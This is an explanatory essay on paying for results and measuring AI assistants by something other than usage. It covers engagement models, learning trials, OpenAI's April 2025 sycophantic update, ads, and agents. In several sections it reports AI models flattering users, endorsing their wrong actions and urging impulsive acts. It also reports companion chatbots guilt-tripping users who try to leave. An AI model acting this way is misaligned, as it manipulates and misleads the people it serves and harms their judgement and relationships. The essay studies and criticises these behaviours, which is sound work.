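BloomTech's repayments depended on graduates' salaries, which are a fairly good measure of success. BloomTech misreported a different number, the placement rate, which it calculated itself and used to attract students. An independent audit of that rate would have helped, as would a rule requiring the school to keep a large part of every agreement until the student had finished paying.

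### Other ways that results contracts fail

A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier customers. In ACCESS, a patient who starts with a depression score of 9 has to stay below 10, while one who starts at 10 has to get down to 5. CMS limits the advantage by paying only the follow-on rate for patients whose scores are all on target from the start. It also forbids companies from excluding a whole condition or dropping patients for doing badly. But companies decide where to advertise, and people who sign up for a health app may be more motivated than average. A fuller remedy would pay more for difficult cases or compare each company with others treating similar patients. CMS makes this kind of adjustment in its public directory but sets the same payment threshold for everyone.

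Companies can also game the measure. Moods vary from week to week, and a company that collects the answers could take the baseline on a bad day and the final score on a good one. Having an outsider choose the date and ask the questions would be safer. A second measure that doesn't affect the payment helps too, because nobody gains by distorting it. ACCESS requires patients to say at the end whether they feel better, worse or unchanged, and the company gets credit for submitting the answer, whatever it is. If a company's scores rose sharply while its patients reported no change, CMS would have good reason to audit it.

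Paying for a measured result draws effort away from whatever the measure leaves out, even if the measure is accurate. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 using the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. They would have reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. When two tasks compete for the same hours and the payer can measure only one, strongly rewarding that one can do more harm than good. The payer may do better with a weak reward or a fixed wage.

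The behavioural health track of ACCESS bases payment on symptoms, and reporting how well patients cope with daily life is optional until the end of 2027. A company paid entirely on symptom scores would have even less reason to help someone return to work or see her friends. This is an argument for guaranteeing half of the payment, even though the guarantee protects companies that achieve little. Measuring daily life as well would help, if the measure is reliable.

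It is often unclear whether the company caused the result. The psychiatrist Robert Trestman told Rebernik that many people with depression recover without treatment within the programme's time frame. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 patients would have met their targets anyway, and its app raises the number to 500. Medicare pays $180,000 for all 500, which works out to $1,800 for each of the 100 additional recoveries. It would have paid $144,000 even if the app had no effect.

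The remedy is to pay companies for the difference between their patients' results and those of a comparison group. ACCESS has such a group, because CMS randomly assigns about 10% of the people who try to enrol in the first year to go without the programme. But CMS uses it to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, not to set each company's pay. A company with 1,000 patients would have only about 111 people in its comparison group. The margin of error would be around ten percentage points, as large as the app's effect in the example. This way of paying would therefore work only for large companies, or for groups of similar companies assessed together.

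Where randomising isn't practical, a payer can match patients with similar people outside the programme. *Value-Based Pilot for Medicaid Members With Substance Use Disorder* (Leininger, 2026) describes a Kentucky pilot that gave an addiction-care provider full financial responsibility for its patients. Their average monthly costs fell from $2,196 to $1,728, while those of matched patients barely changed. The estimated saving was $487 a month, but the plausible range was $48 to $925, so a contract based on the estimate could badly overpay or underpay the provider. Matching also can't account for differences missing from the records, such as how much someone wants to quit.

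Finally, the money may arrive too late. Suppose an ACCESS company spends $12 a month on each of 1,000 patients. It receives $15,000 a month for six months and nothing for the next six, so by the end of the year it has spent $54,000 more than it has received. If it reaches the 50% threshold, it later receives another $90,000 and makes a profit of $36,000. But it needs enough cash to last until then, and the more patients it enrols, the more it needs. Earlier payments for reaching milestones would help. BloomTech solved the same problem by selling its agreements, which got it the money sooner but left it with less at stake in whether students found jobs. A company can keep its incentive if it instead borrows against future payments and remains liable if they don't come.

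### Could a general-purpose assistant be paid for results?

A student might ask an AI assistant to help with her essays, dispute a phone bill and talk with her late at night. Help with the phone bill would be easy to price by results. If the assistant's letter got her $40 back, the company could take $8. To price the essay help this way, the company would have to test her unaided writing at the start and end of term. The late-night conversation might matter most to her, but nobody could write a contract that tied payment to its results.

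If she paid only when an answer helped, she could also save money by saying that it hadn't. Customer-service agents avoid this problem because the person with the question isn't the one paying. Checking her claims would cost more than most answers are worth, and the company would have to track her marks, health and bank account. With a flat subscription, nobody has to report or check whether an answer helped.

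Charging for some results and not others would also change the assistant. If the company earned a fifth of every refund and nothing from the late-night conversation, its engineers would have good reason to work on refunds. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, and it is worse for a product with thousands of uses than for an app that treats one condition.

Results contracts are more practical for specific services built on the same technology, especially where someone else already measures the outcome. A school could pay $40 per pupil for a writing tutor, plus $60 for each pupil who reaches an agreed standard in a supervised exam without help. The school runs the exam anyway, and pupils gain nothing by failing it. To avoid paying for progress pupils would have made without the tutor, the school could start half of its classes a term later and base the bonus on the difference in results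 between the two groups. The tutoring company would then earn more by teaching pupils to write than by writing for them, and it would lose no money if they stopped using the tutor after the exam.

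## What should a company measure instead of time spent?

A school can pay a tutoring company by exam results, but exams come once or twice a year, and the company may change its product every week. Between exams, the company's staff need another way to tell which version is better. Usage is the obvious choice because software records it at almost no cost, but usage figures can mislead even a company that cares only about its users.

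### Longer visits and unhappier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy and infers what they want from what they do. It can make the same mistake as a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

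In the model, two systems share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive. If it likes the video she has just watched, she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether she stays. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what she really wants.

Each video is worth v to her on average while system 2 is interested, and watching it costs her W, the value of doing something else. After each video there is a chance q that system 2 still wants another. Once it has had enough, there is a chance p each time that system 1 carries her on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos and then watches another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want, so:

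session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. She gains 0.5 from each video she wants and loses 1 on each video she doesn't.

| Version of the app | q | p | Videos she wants | Videos she doesn't want | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 87% | 0% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
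| More moreish | 80% | 71% | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen her visits by half, so the company can't tell from session length alone which one benefited her. If the company made it slightly harder still to stop watching its videos, visiting would leave her worse off and she would stop opening the app. The company would see her visits grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. An AI assistant could hold interest this way by spreading one explanation over five messages. Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because it is often more enjoyable too. In one of the paper's examples, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising and benefit falls.

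To tell whether users stay because they are interested or because they are hooked, a company needs information from outside the session. It can ask a sample of users how long they had meant to stay and compare that with their actual time, which shows how much the product keeps them past the point they intended. It can count visitors as well as minutes, because longer visits by fewer people suggest content that is hard to stop consuming. It can also insert a break and see who leaves, since people who are still interested will carry on and those who are merely hooked get a chance to stop. The company shouldn't aim for zero regret, though, because it could achieve that by driving everyone away.

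In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app. But people often turned back when the app one sec made them pause before opening Instagram, which suggests that impulses can start visits as well as prolong them. If so, a steady number of visitors is weaker evidence that people value the product. The model also leaves out habits, which grow with use.

### People like being flattered

A company could ask users to rate each answer instead. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, explains in *Are you the customer, or the product?* that a thumbs-up is cheap to collect, whereas finding out whether an answer was true or helped the user is slow and expensive. But people give high ratings to flattery.

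*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 leading AI models take the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. Some had a model that endorsed what they had done, and others had one that disapproved. People with the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to make amends, and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Across the three experiments, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

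Some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery, because the other model disapproved of people's actions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with an impartial one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. The flattering model still left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, an impartial and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

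The flattering model would therefore have done better on ratings, return visits and a free choice between versions. This is a practical danger. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because it flattered people too much.

### Finished tasks and short searches

*Task completion* is the share of requests that end with the user getting what she asked for. A company can measure it by asking users or by having an AI model judge a sample of conversations. It suits the disputed phone bill, where one message that settles the dispute is better than five. It fails for the weekly essay, because the assistant completes that task perfectly by writing the essay for her. The result also depends on who does the counting, since definitions of a "resolved" customer-service case differ.

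Search engines can do the equivalent by counting good abandonment, which is when a search ends without a click because the results page supplied the answer. Even Hwang and colleagues' improved model often misjudged these searches, and success is harder to detect for an AI assistant because most conversations end without a click, whether they went well or badly. The company can check whether the user asks the same question again the next day, which would suggest that the first answer failed. But a user who doesn't ask again may have either solved the problem or taken it to a rival.

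### Asking people later

A company can run a *delayed survey*, asking a sample of users weeks after a conversation whether they regret the time or are better off for it. Hinge similarly asks whether a date went well. LawZero suggests judging an assistant by whether the decision it helped with still looks right a month later. The delay gives people time to discover that a confident answer was wrong.

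Many people don't answer surveys, however, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people stop using a tutor and 300 of them answer a survey, of whom 210 say they learned what they wanted. The success rate is 70% among those who answered, but it could be anywhere from 21% to 91% among all 1,000. The company could narrow that range by picking 100 of the 700 who didn't answer at random and paying them to reply.

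People also misjudge how much they have learned. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a school experiment in which students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse in an exam than classmates without one, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Conversely, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores but not their own estimates of what they knew.

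Surveys provide far less data than usage records, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use them mainly to find out where usage is a reliable guide. A company can keep relying on usage data if the changes that increase use of its product also increase later satisfaction, but it should stop if those changes reduce satisfaction.

A company can make its questions more precise by asking about *progress on the user's own goal*. The student might write in September that she wants to plan an essay alone by Christmas, and then rate her progress each month. The score is the share of users who report reaching their goals, or their average progress. This works for users with different aims, since somebody who only wants her phone bill fixed doesn't have to claim she is learning. But people drop goals or set easy ones, and a company can steer them towards easy ones to raise its score. Many people also start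 using a product when things are going unusually badly, so some would report progress even without it.

### Holding a group back

To find out whether a new feature caused an improvement, a company can withhold it from randomly chosen users for months and compare them with everybody else. Such experiments can run for years, as Facebook's test of removing ads did.

A company whose assistant has ten million users could withhold a feature from 1% of them for a year. If a tenth of those 100,000 people answer a survey and about half report progress, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A small company can't do this, and even a large one may find the feature obsolete by the time the results arrive. People in the held-back group can also get something similar from a competitor, which makes the feature look less effective than it is. And if the company compares only return visits, even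 a year-long test will lead it to choose flattery.

The company also has to randomise people, not single sessions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial on Eedi, an online maths platform used in British schools. For each session, the researchers randomly chose whether a student got help from a human tutor or from LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. The model helped students correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did. But because the same students got both kinds of help, the trial couldn't show how a term of AI tutoring would affect them.

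*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, also needs careful interpretation. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, so differences between these groups can show cause and effect. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

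The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. A company therefore can't conclude that cutting use would make anybody less lonely. To find out, it could offer a daily limit to a randomly chosen half of the people who volunteer for one.

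### Taking the tool away

If a product is supposed to teach a skill, the most direct test is to see what people can do without it. Bastani and colleagues ran this kind of test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

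The classes differed only in the practice period, when some had their textbooks and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a guarded tutor based on the same model. The guarded tutor was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, and its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences between the classes.

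| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A company that tracked completed exercises would have thought the chatbot was helping. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. The same company would have been right to prefer the tutor to the plain chatbot, but it would have overestimated how much the tutor taught.

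When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Their analysis suggests that pupils learned less more because they relied on it for solutions than because of its mistakes.

Plain chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. In a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.068), although the AI group also wrote better essays without AI. A few more students in the AI group broke the rules in the first test, which might explain about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody broke them in the second.

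Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student up seven or eight places from the middle of a class of 100. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found the opposite in randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI did better work while they had it, but once it was gone, they did worse than people who had never had it, and more of them gave up.

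The task probably explains part of the disagreement. A pupil can finish a maths exercise by copying the answer, but the undergraduates mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and those with access spent slightly more time reading and searching and less time writing. A company therefore has to test its own product on the skill it claims to teach rather than rely on somebody else's trial.

Unaided tests have their own weaknesses. Few people will take a test for an app, and those who volunteer may be the ones who expect to do well. A test on the same day doesn't show what people later forget, and a company that knows the questions can train users to pass it. Users also improve through school and practice, so the scores mean little without a comparison group. And the test is pointless when people don't want to learn the skill, as with the student who had help writing to the phone company.

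### A scorecard for a writing tutor

Falling use of a learning product can mean that its users are learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform in the years after ChatGPT's release. It links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and less knowledge gained from them. The study is observational, but a company pursuing lower usage should worry most about this outcome, where people spend less time and also benefit less.

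A scorecard for a writing tutor should therefore report both usage and how well students write without the tutor. In a hypothetical trial, a company randomly divides 3,000 pupils into three equal groups. The first gets a version that comments on their drafts, the second gets one that offers general writing tips, and the third starts using the tutor a term later.

| Measure | Comments on drafts | General tips | No tutor yet |
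|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly messages per pupil, first month | 40 | 40 | none |
| Weekly messages per pupil, last month | 8 | 8 | none |
| Unaided essay score, start of term | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unaided essay score, end of term | 64 | 52 | 53 |
| Say they can now write without help | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Have another tool write their essays | 8% | 45% | 20% |

Use of both versions of the tutor falls by 80%. Pupils who got comments on their drafts finish 11 points ahead of pupils without a tutor, and more than half feel able to write alone. Those who got general tips finish a point behind pupils without a tutor, and nearly half now get their essays from another tool. A company that took its falling message count as a success would not notice that this second group had given up on the tutor.

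The company has to test every pupil, including those who stopped using the tutor in the second week. If only active users wrote the final essay, the general tips might look effective because the keenest pupils had stayed.

Waiting until the end of term is slow, so the company could also track what pupils ask for. Contractor and Reyes used an AI model to sort students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61% of AI users worked with the chatbot, 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. The students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this result. Still, a rising share of requests for finished text would be a useful early warning. Conversation logs are also more reliable than students' own reports. Of the students with access, 29%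 had the chatbot draft text for them, but only 17% reported it.

### Who decides how much is too much?

A company that collects all this could start deciding when a person has had enough help, and many users would resent it. An adult who enjoys talking to a flattering chatbot for two hours hasn't asked the company to judge how she spends her time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't resolve this objection, because they assume that a person's real preferences are those of the thoughtful system. Some people would also value pleasures they didn't plan.

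But a company can measure benefit without locking anybody out. It has to choose between versions of its product anyway, and if it always keeps the one people use more, it is already assuming that more use is better.

A company could measure endorsed reliance, which is whether the user would, on reflection, approve of her dependence on the product. This leaves the judgement to her. The company could ask her at a quiet moment which things she wants to learn and which she just wants done, then judge its results by her answers. If she also wants a time limit, she can set it herself, as most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did when they had the option.

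A student's approval means little if she doesn't know how the product affects her learning. The pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study didn't realise that the plain chatbot had lowered their marks, so many of them might have endorsed it. The company should show a student what she can write unaided before asking whether she is happy with the arrangement.

Using the product can also change what a user approves of. After three weeks, people who talked to Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering model were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. If they then say they approve of relying on it, the flattery may be part of the reason. A company that also asks users whether they'd approve of this reliance before they start would at least see whether their answer has changed.

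Users aren't always the only people with a stake in how a product is used. A schoolboy may sincerely want a chatbot to write all his essays, but his parents and teachers have a say in that. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in a quarrel after talking to a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot disapproved of their actions, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot flattered them. The people who got no apology weren't users, so a survey of users would have missed them.

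## Have AI assistant companies kept their promises not to chase usage?

ChatGPT users can't see which figures OpenAI looks at when it chooses between two versions, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Five months later, its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) made a firmer commitment: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

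Neither statement rules out wanting more use. In the August post, OpenAI also said it expected people whom ChatGPT helps to want it to do more for them and to subscribe "for the long haul". A company could follow the exact wording of both promises while trying to get everybody to open the app every day. So whether OpenAI has kept its word depends partly on whether one judges the promises by that wording or by what an ordinary user would take them to mean.

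### The update that flattered people

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early view that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

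OpenAI had first tested several candidate versions on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway, and said a week later that this was "the wrong call".

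The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts of the staff whose job was to notice such problems. Neither account suggests that anyone set out to make the model flattering. The company chose the version people liked and returned to, and in the experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues, people liked and returned to the flattering version.

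Withdrawing the update only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. It didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from those cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse, but they show why a delay of a few months mattered.

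OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when trials with users look good. The second commitment matters more because it would have stopped the April update. Outsiders can't check whether the company has ever acted on it.

### A target for daily users

ChatGPT began as a research demonstration, and some of OpenAI's staff saw no reason to count its users. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters this was controversial at the time. By April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

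In October 2025, two months after OpenAI's post about wanting people to get back to their lives, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo's goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said people's return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

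A daily-user target doesn't break a promise about time spent. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, and half of them open it on any given day. A 5% rise means 20 million more people a day. OpenAI could reach that by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits as the existing ones, or by getting existing users to open the app on 3.7 days a week on average instead of 3.5. Neither way requires anybody to stay longer. But the second means strengthening a habit, and a user who had read the August post might be surprised that the company had set a deadline for doing that.

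The target's context is more worrying than its size. If the employees described Turley's message accurately, OpenAI had made its chatbot less flattering for safety reasons, found that people liked it less, and treated this as an emergency. By mid-October Altman had said that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and customers could choose a friendlier personality. That is a reasonable answer to people who found the new model cold, but it also means that the amount of flattery again depends on users' preferences, and relying on those had gone wrong in April.

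In December Altman declared a "code red" as well, this time putting off work on advertising and agents so staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Competition pushed the company to work on a better product and, for a few weeks, to delay ads. ChatGPT still fell short of the billion weekly users OpenAI had hoped for by the end of 2025. Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, put the number at 910 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a problem.

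These targets are known only because employees talked. The memo's other goals, the bonuses tied to them and the results of most trials remain private. OpenAI has applied to sell shares to the public, which normally means disclosing a good deal about customers and revenue, but *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the company filed the first papers confidentially in June 2026.

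### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI never promised to do without advertising. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising* quotes its finance chief, Sarah Friar, saying the company had "no active plans" for ads but was open to other sources of revenue. ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says people who don't want ads can pay for a more expensive plan, or stay on the free one and get fewer messages a day.

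The free option without ads is unusual and suits someone who wants to use ChatGPT less, but its terms are less generous than they first sound. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people who choose it may also lose tools such as image generation and deep research. When they reach their limit, a banner may offer them the choice to upgrade or "Show ads". OpenAI is then offering more use, in return for seeing ads, to someone who might otherwise have stopped for the day. It has an ordinary reason for doing this, since messages cost money to provide. It hasn't said how many people choose the option or how many switch back at the banner.

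Some of OpenAI's rules weaken the link between ads and overuse. The company doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. A two-hour conversation about loneliness should therefore earn nothing directly from advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or other results, so ChatGPT can make money from a five-minute conversation about running shoes, as a search engine can from a quick search, provided that people keep bringing it their shopping questions.

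OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than a billion weekly users, many of whom see no ads. If a message costs 0.4 cents, as in one of the earlier examples, a dollar pays for 250 messages a year, or about five a week. At that level of ad revenue, OpenAI has little to gain from a free user who chats all day.

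Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 per user that year, enough to pay for 25 messages a day at the same cost per message. Income per user would have to rise about 36-fold, while the number of users would have to rise less than threefold. Higher prices per click could supply part of the increase in income per user, but the rest would have to come from showing more ads, either by putting them in more answers or by getting people to ask more questions.

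OpenAI is also behind schedule to earn $2.5 billion from ads this year. Even if ads had earned at the August rate from the first day, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of that month. They would then have to earn at nearly six times that rate for the remaining four months to reach the target. A company in that position may still refuse to optimise for time spent, but refusing will cost it more each year.

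In March OpenAI reported that ads hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it didn't publish the measures. The claim is believable, because Facebook users barely changed how long they stayed when researchers hid ads from them. But it doesn't show whether ads have changed what OpenAI builds. Since October 2026, for example, shoppers have been able to upload a selfie to see how clothes would look on them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. People may well want this, and it also produces the kind of conversation advertisers pay for. A few days earlier the company had added flashcards, which do little for advertisers and could help a student manage an exam on her own.

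### Anthropic's pledge and its income

Anthropic took the opposite position on ads. In February 2026, in a post called *Claude is a space to think*, it said that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Its main argument was that even ads kept apart from the answers would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic did not rule out changing the policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

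Anthropic's published constitution for Claude applies the same idea to the model's behaviour. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should encourage only the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. This is more specific than a promise about time spent, and readers can compare it with what Claude writes. But the constitution describes how Claude should behave, not how it does, and it doesn't bind the people who set the company's sales targets.

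A company that gives up ads can still have other reasons to want more use. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, many of which pay by the token, so its revenue rises with their use. It therefore benefits when programmers come to rely on Claude for code they used to write themselves. Most of those programmers presumably approve of relying on it, and their employers have a reason to monitor the cost. A student on a flat subscription pays the same however much she uses Claude, but Anthropic still wants her to renew, even without advertisers to please.

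Anthropic's pledge has also been easier to keep than the same pledge would be for OpenAI. By April 2026 Anthropic was gaining ground in the coding and business markets, according to Bloomberg, while OpenAI had hundreds of millions of free users to pay for. This doesn't make the pledge insincere, but it hasn't yet faced a hard test, such as a year in which business revenue falls and a large free audience is the obvious way to replace it.

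Anthropic's record on ads is easy to check because anyone can see whether Claude shows them. If the company has internal targets for daily users or renewals, the public can't see them, just as it couldn't see OpenAI's until employees described them to reporters.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta already had enormous advertising businesses when they launched their assistants, and an assistant can help such a business make money without showing ads itself. Ji and colleagues note that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. Somebody who asks Meta's assistant about hiking trails may later see ads for boots on Instagram. Even a one-minute conversation can earn money by improving the ads a user sees elsewhere, though longer and more personal conversations give the company more information.

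Google is more direct in search, where it uses both the question and the text of the generated answer to choose ads for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. A good summary lets the user leave sooner, which fits Google's old aim of getting people off its pages quickly, and Google can still charge an advertiser when the user clicks an ad.

In public, both companies mostly report how many people use their products. Alphabet, Google's parent, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Somebody who asks one question in a month counts the same in that total as somebody who talks to Gemini for three hours a day. A monthly count puts less pressure on a company to encourage heavy use than a daily target would, but it is an equally poor measure of whether people benefited. Neither company has made a public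 commitment as specific as OpenAI's on time spent, so outsiders have less to judge them against.

### Companion apps

The conflict is sharpest when conversation is the whole product. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Their users have no task to finish, so the conversation has no natural end and they have to say goodbye to leave.

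*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, examined how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye. The researchers collected 200 farewells from each of six popular apps and classified the chatbots' replies. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though the character were physically holding them back. The rates ranged from about 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The researchers found no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being.

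They then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion and received either a plain or a manipulative reply when they said goodbye. The manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The more coercive replies also made people more inclined to leave the app for good and speak badly of it, so they might increase messages while reducing the customer's lifetime value.

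The audit shows what the chatbots wrote but can't establish why. A developer may have asked for clingy characters or trained the model on the longest conversations. The model may also have picked up the habit from fiction, where goodbyes are often dramatic. The cause makes little difference to the user, and a company that reads its own logs could find the pattern as easily as the researchers did. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid this behavior.

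Character.AI was one of the five, and it gave manipulative replies to roughly a quarter of farewells. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and the buyer will get users' data, except for minors' accounts and data. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

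The public facts do not support blaming the bankruptcy on chasing engagement or on turning teenagers away. Lawsuits cost money and frighten investors, and so does serving long conversations to people who mostly pay nothing. General-purpose assistants had meanwhile become good at playing characters for free. Several of these causes probably worked together, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The bankruptcy does show that very heavy use does not guarantee a working business.

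### Agents that work while the user is away

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives her dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. A dot could find an overcharge on her phone bill, write to the company and tell her when the refund arrives, without her opening ChatGPT. In December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's own agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

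Agents are the best product the industry has yet offered to people who want their time back. OpenAI pointed out in August 2025 that an agent could help people reach their goals without being in the app at all. But agents also make a promise about time spent very easy to keep. Suppose a freelance translator used to spend 40 minutes a day with an assistant, and now spends five minutes checking what her agent has done. Over a year, the agent has learned her clients' habits, taken over her invoices and gained access to her email, calendar and bank account. Her screen time has fallen, but she depends on the product far more than before, and to leave it she would have to rebuild a year of arrangements.

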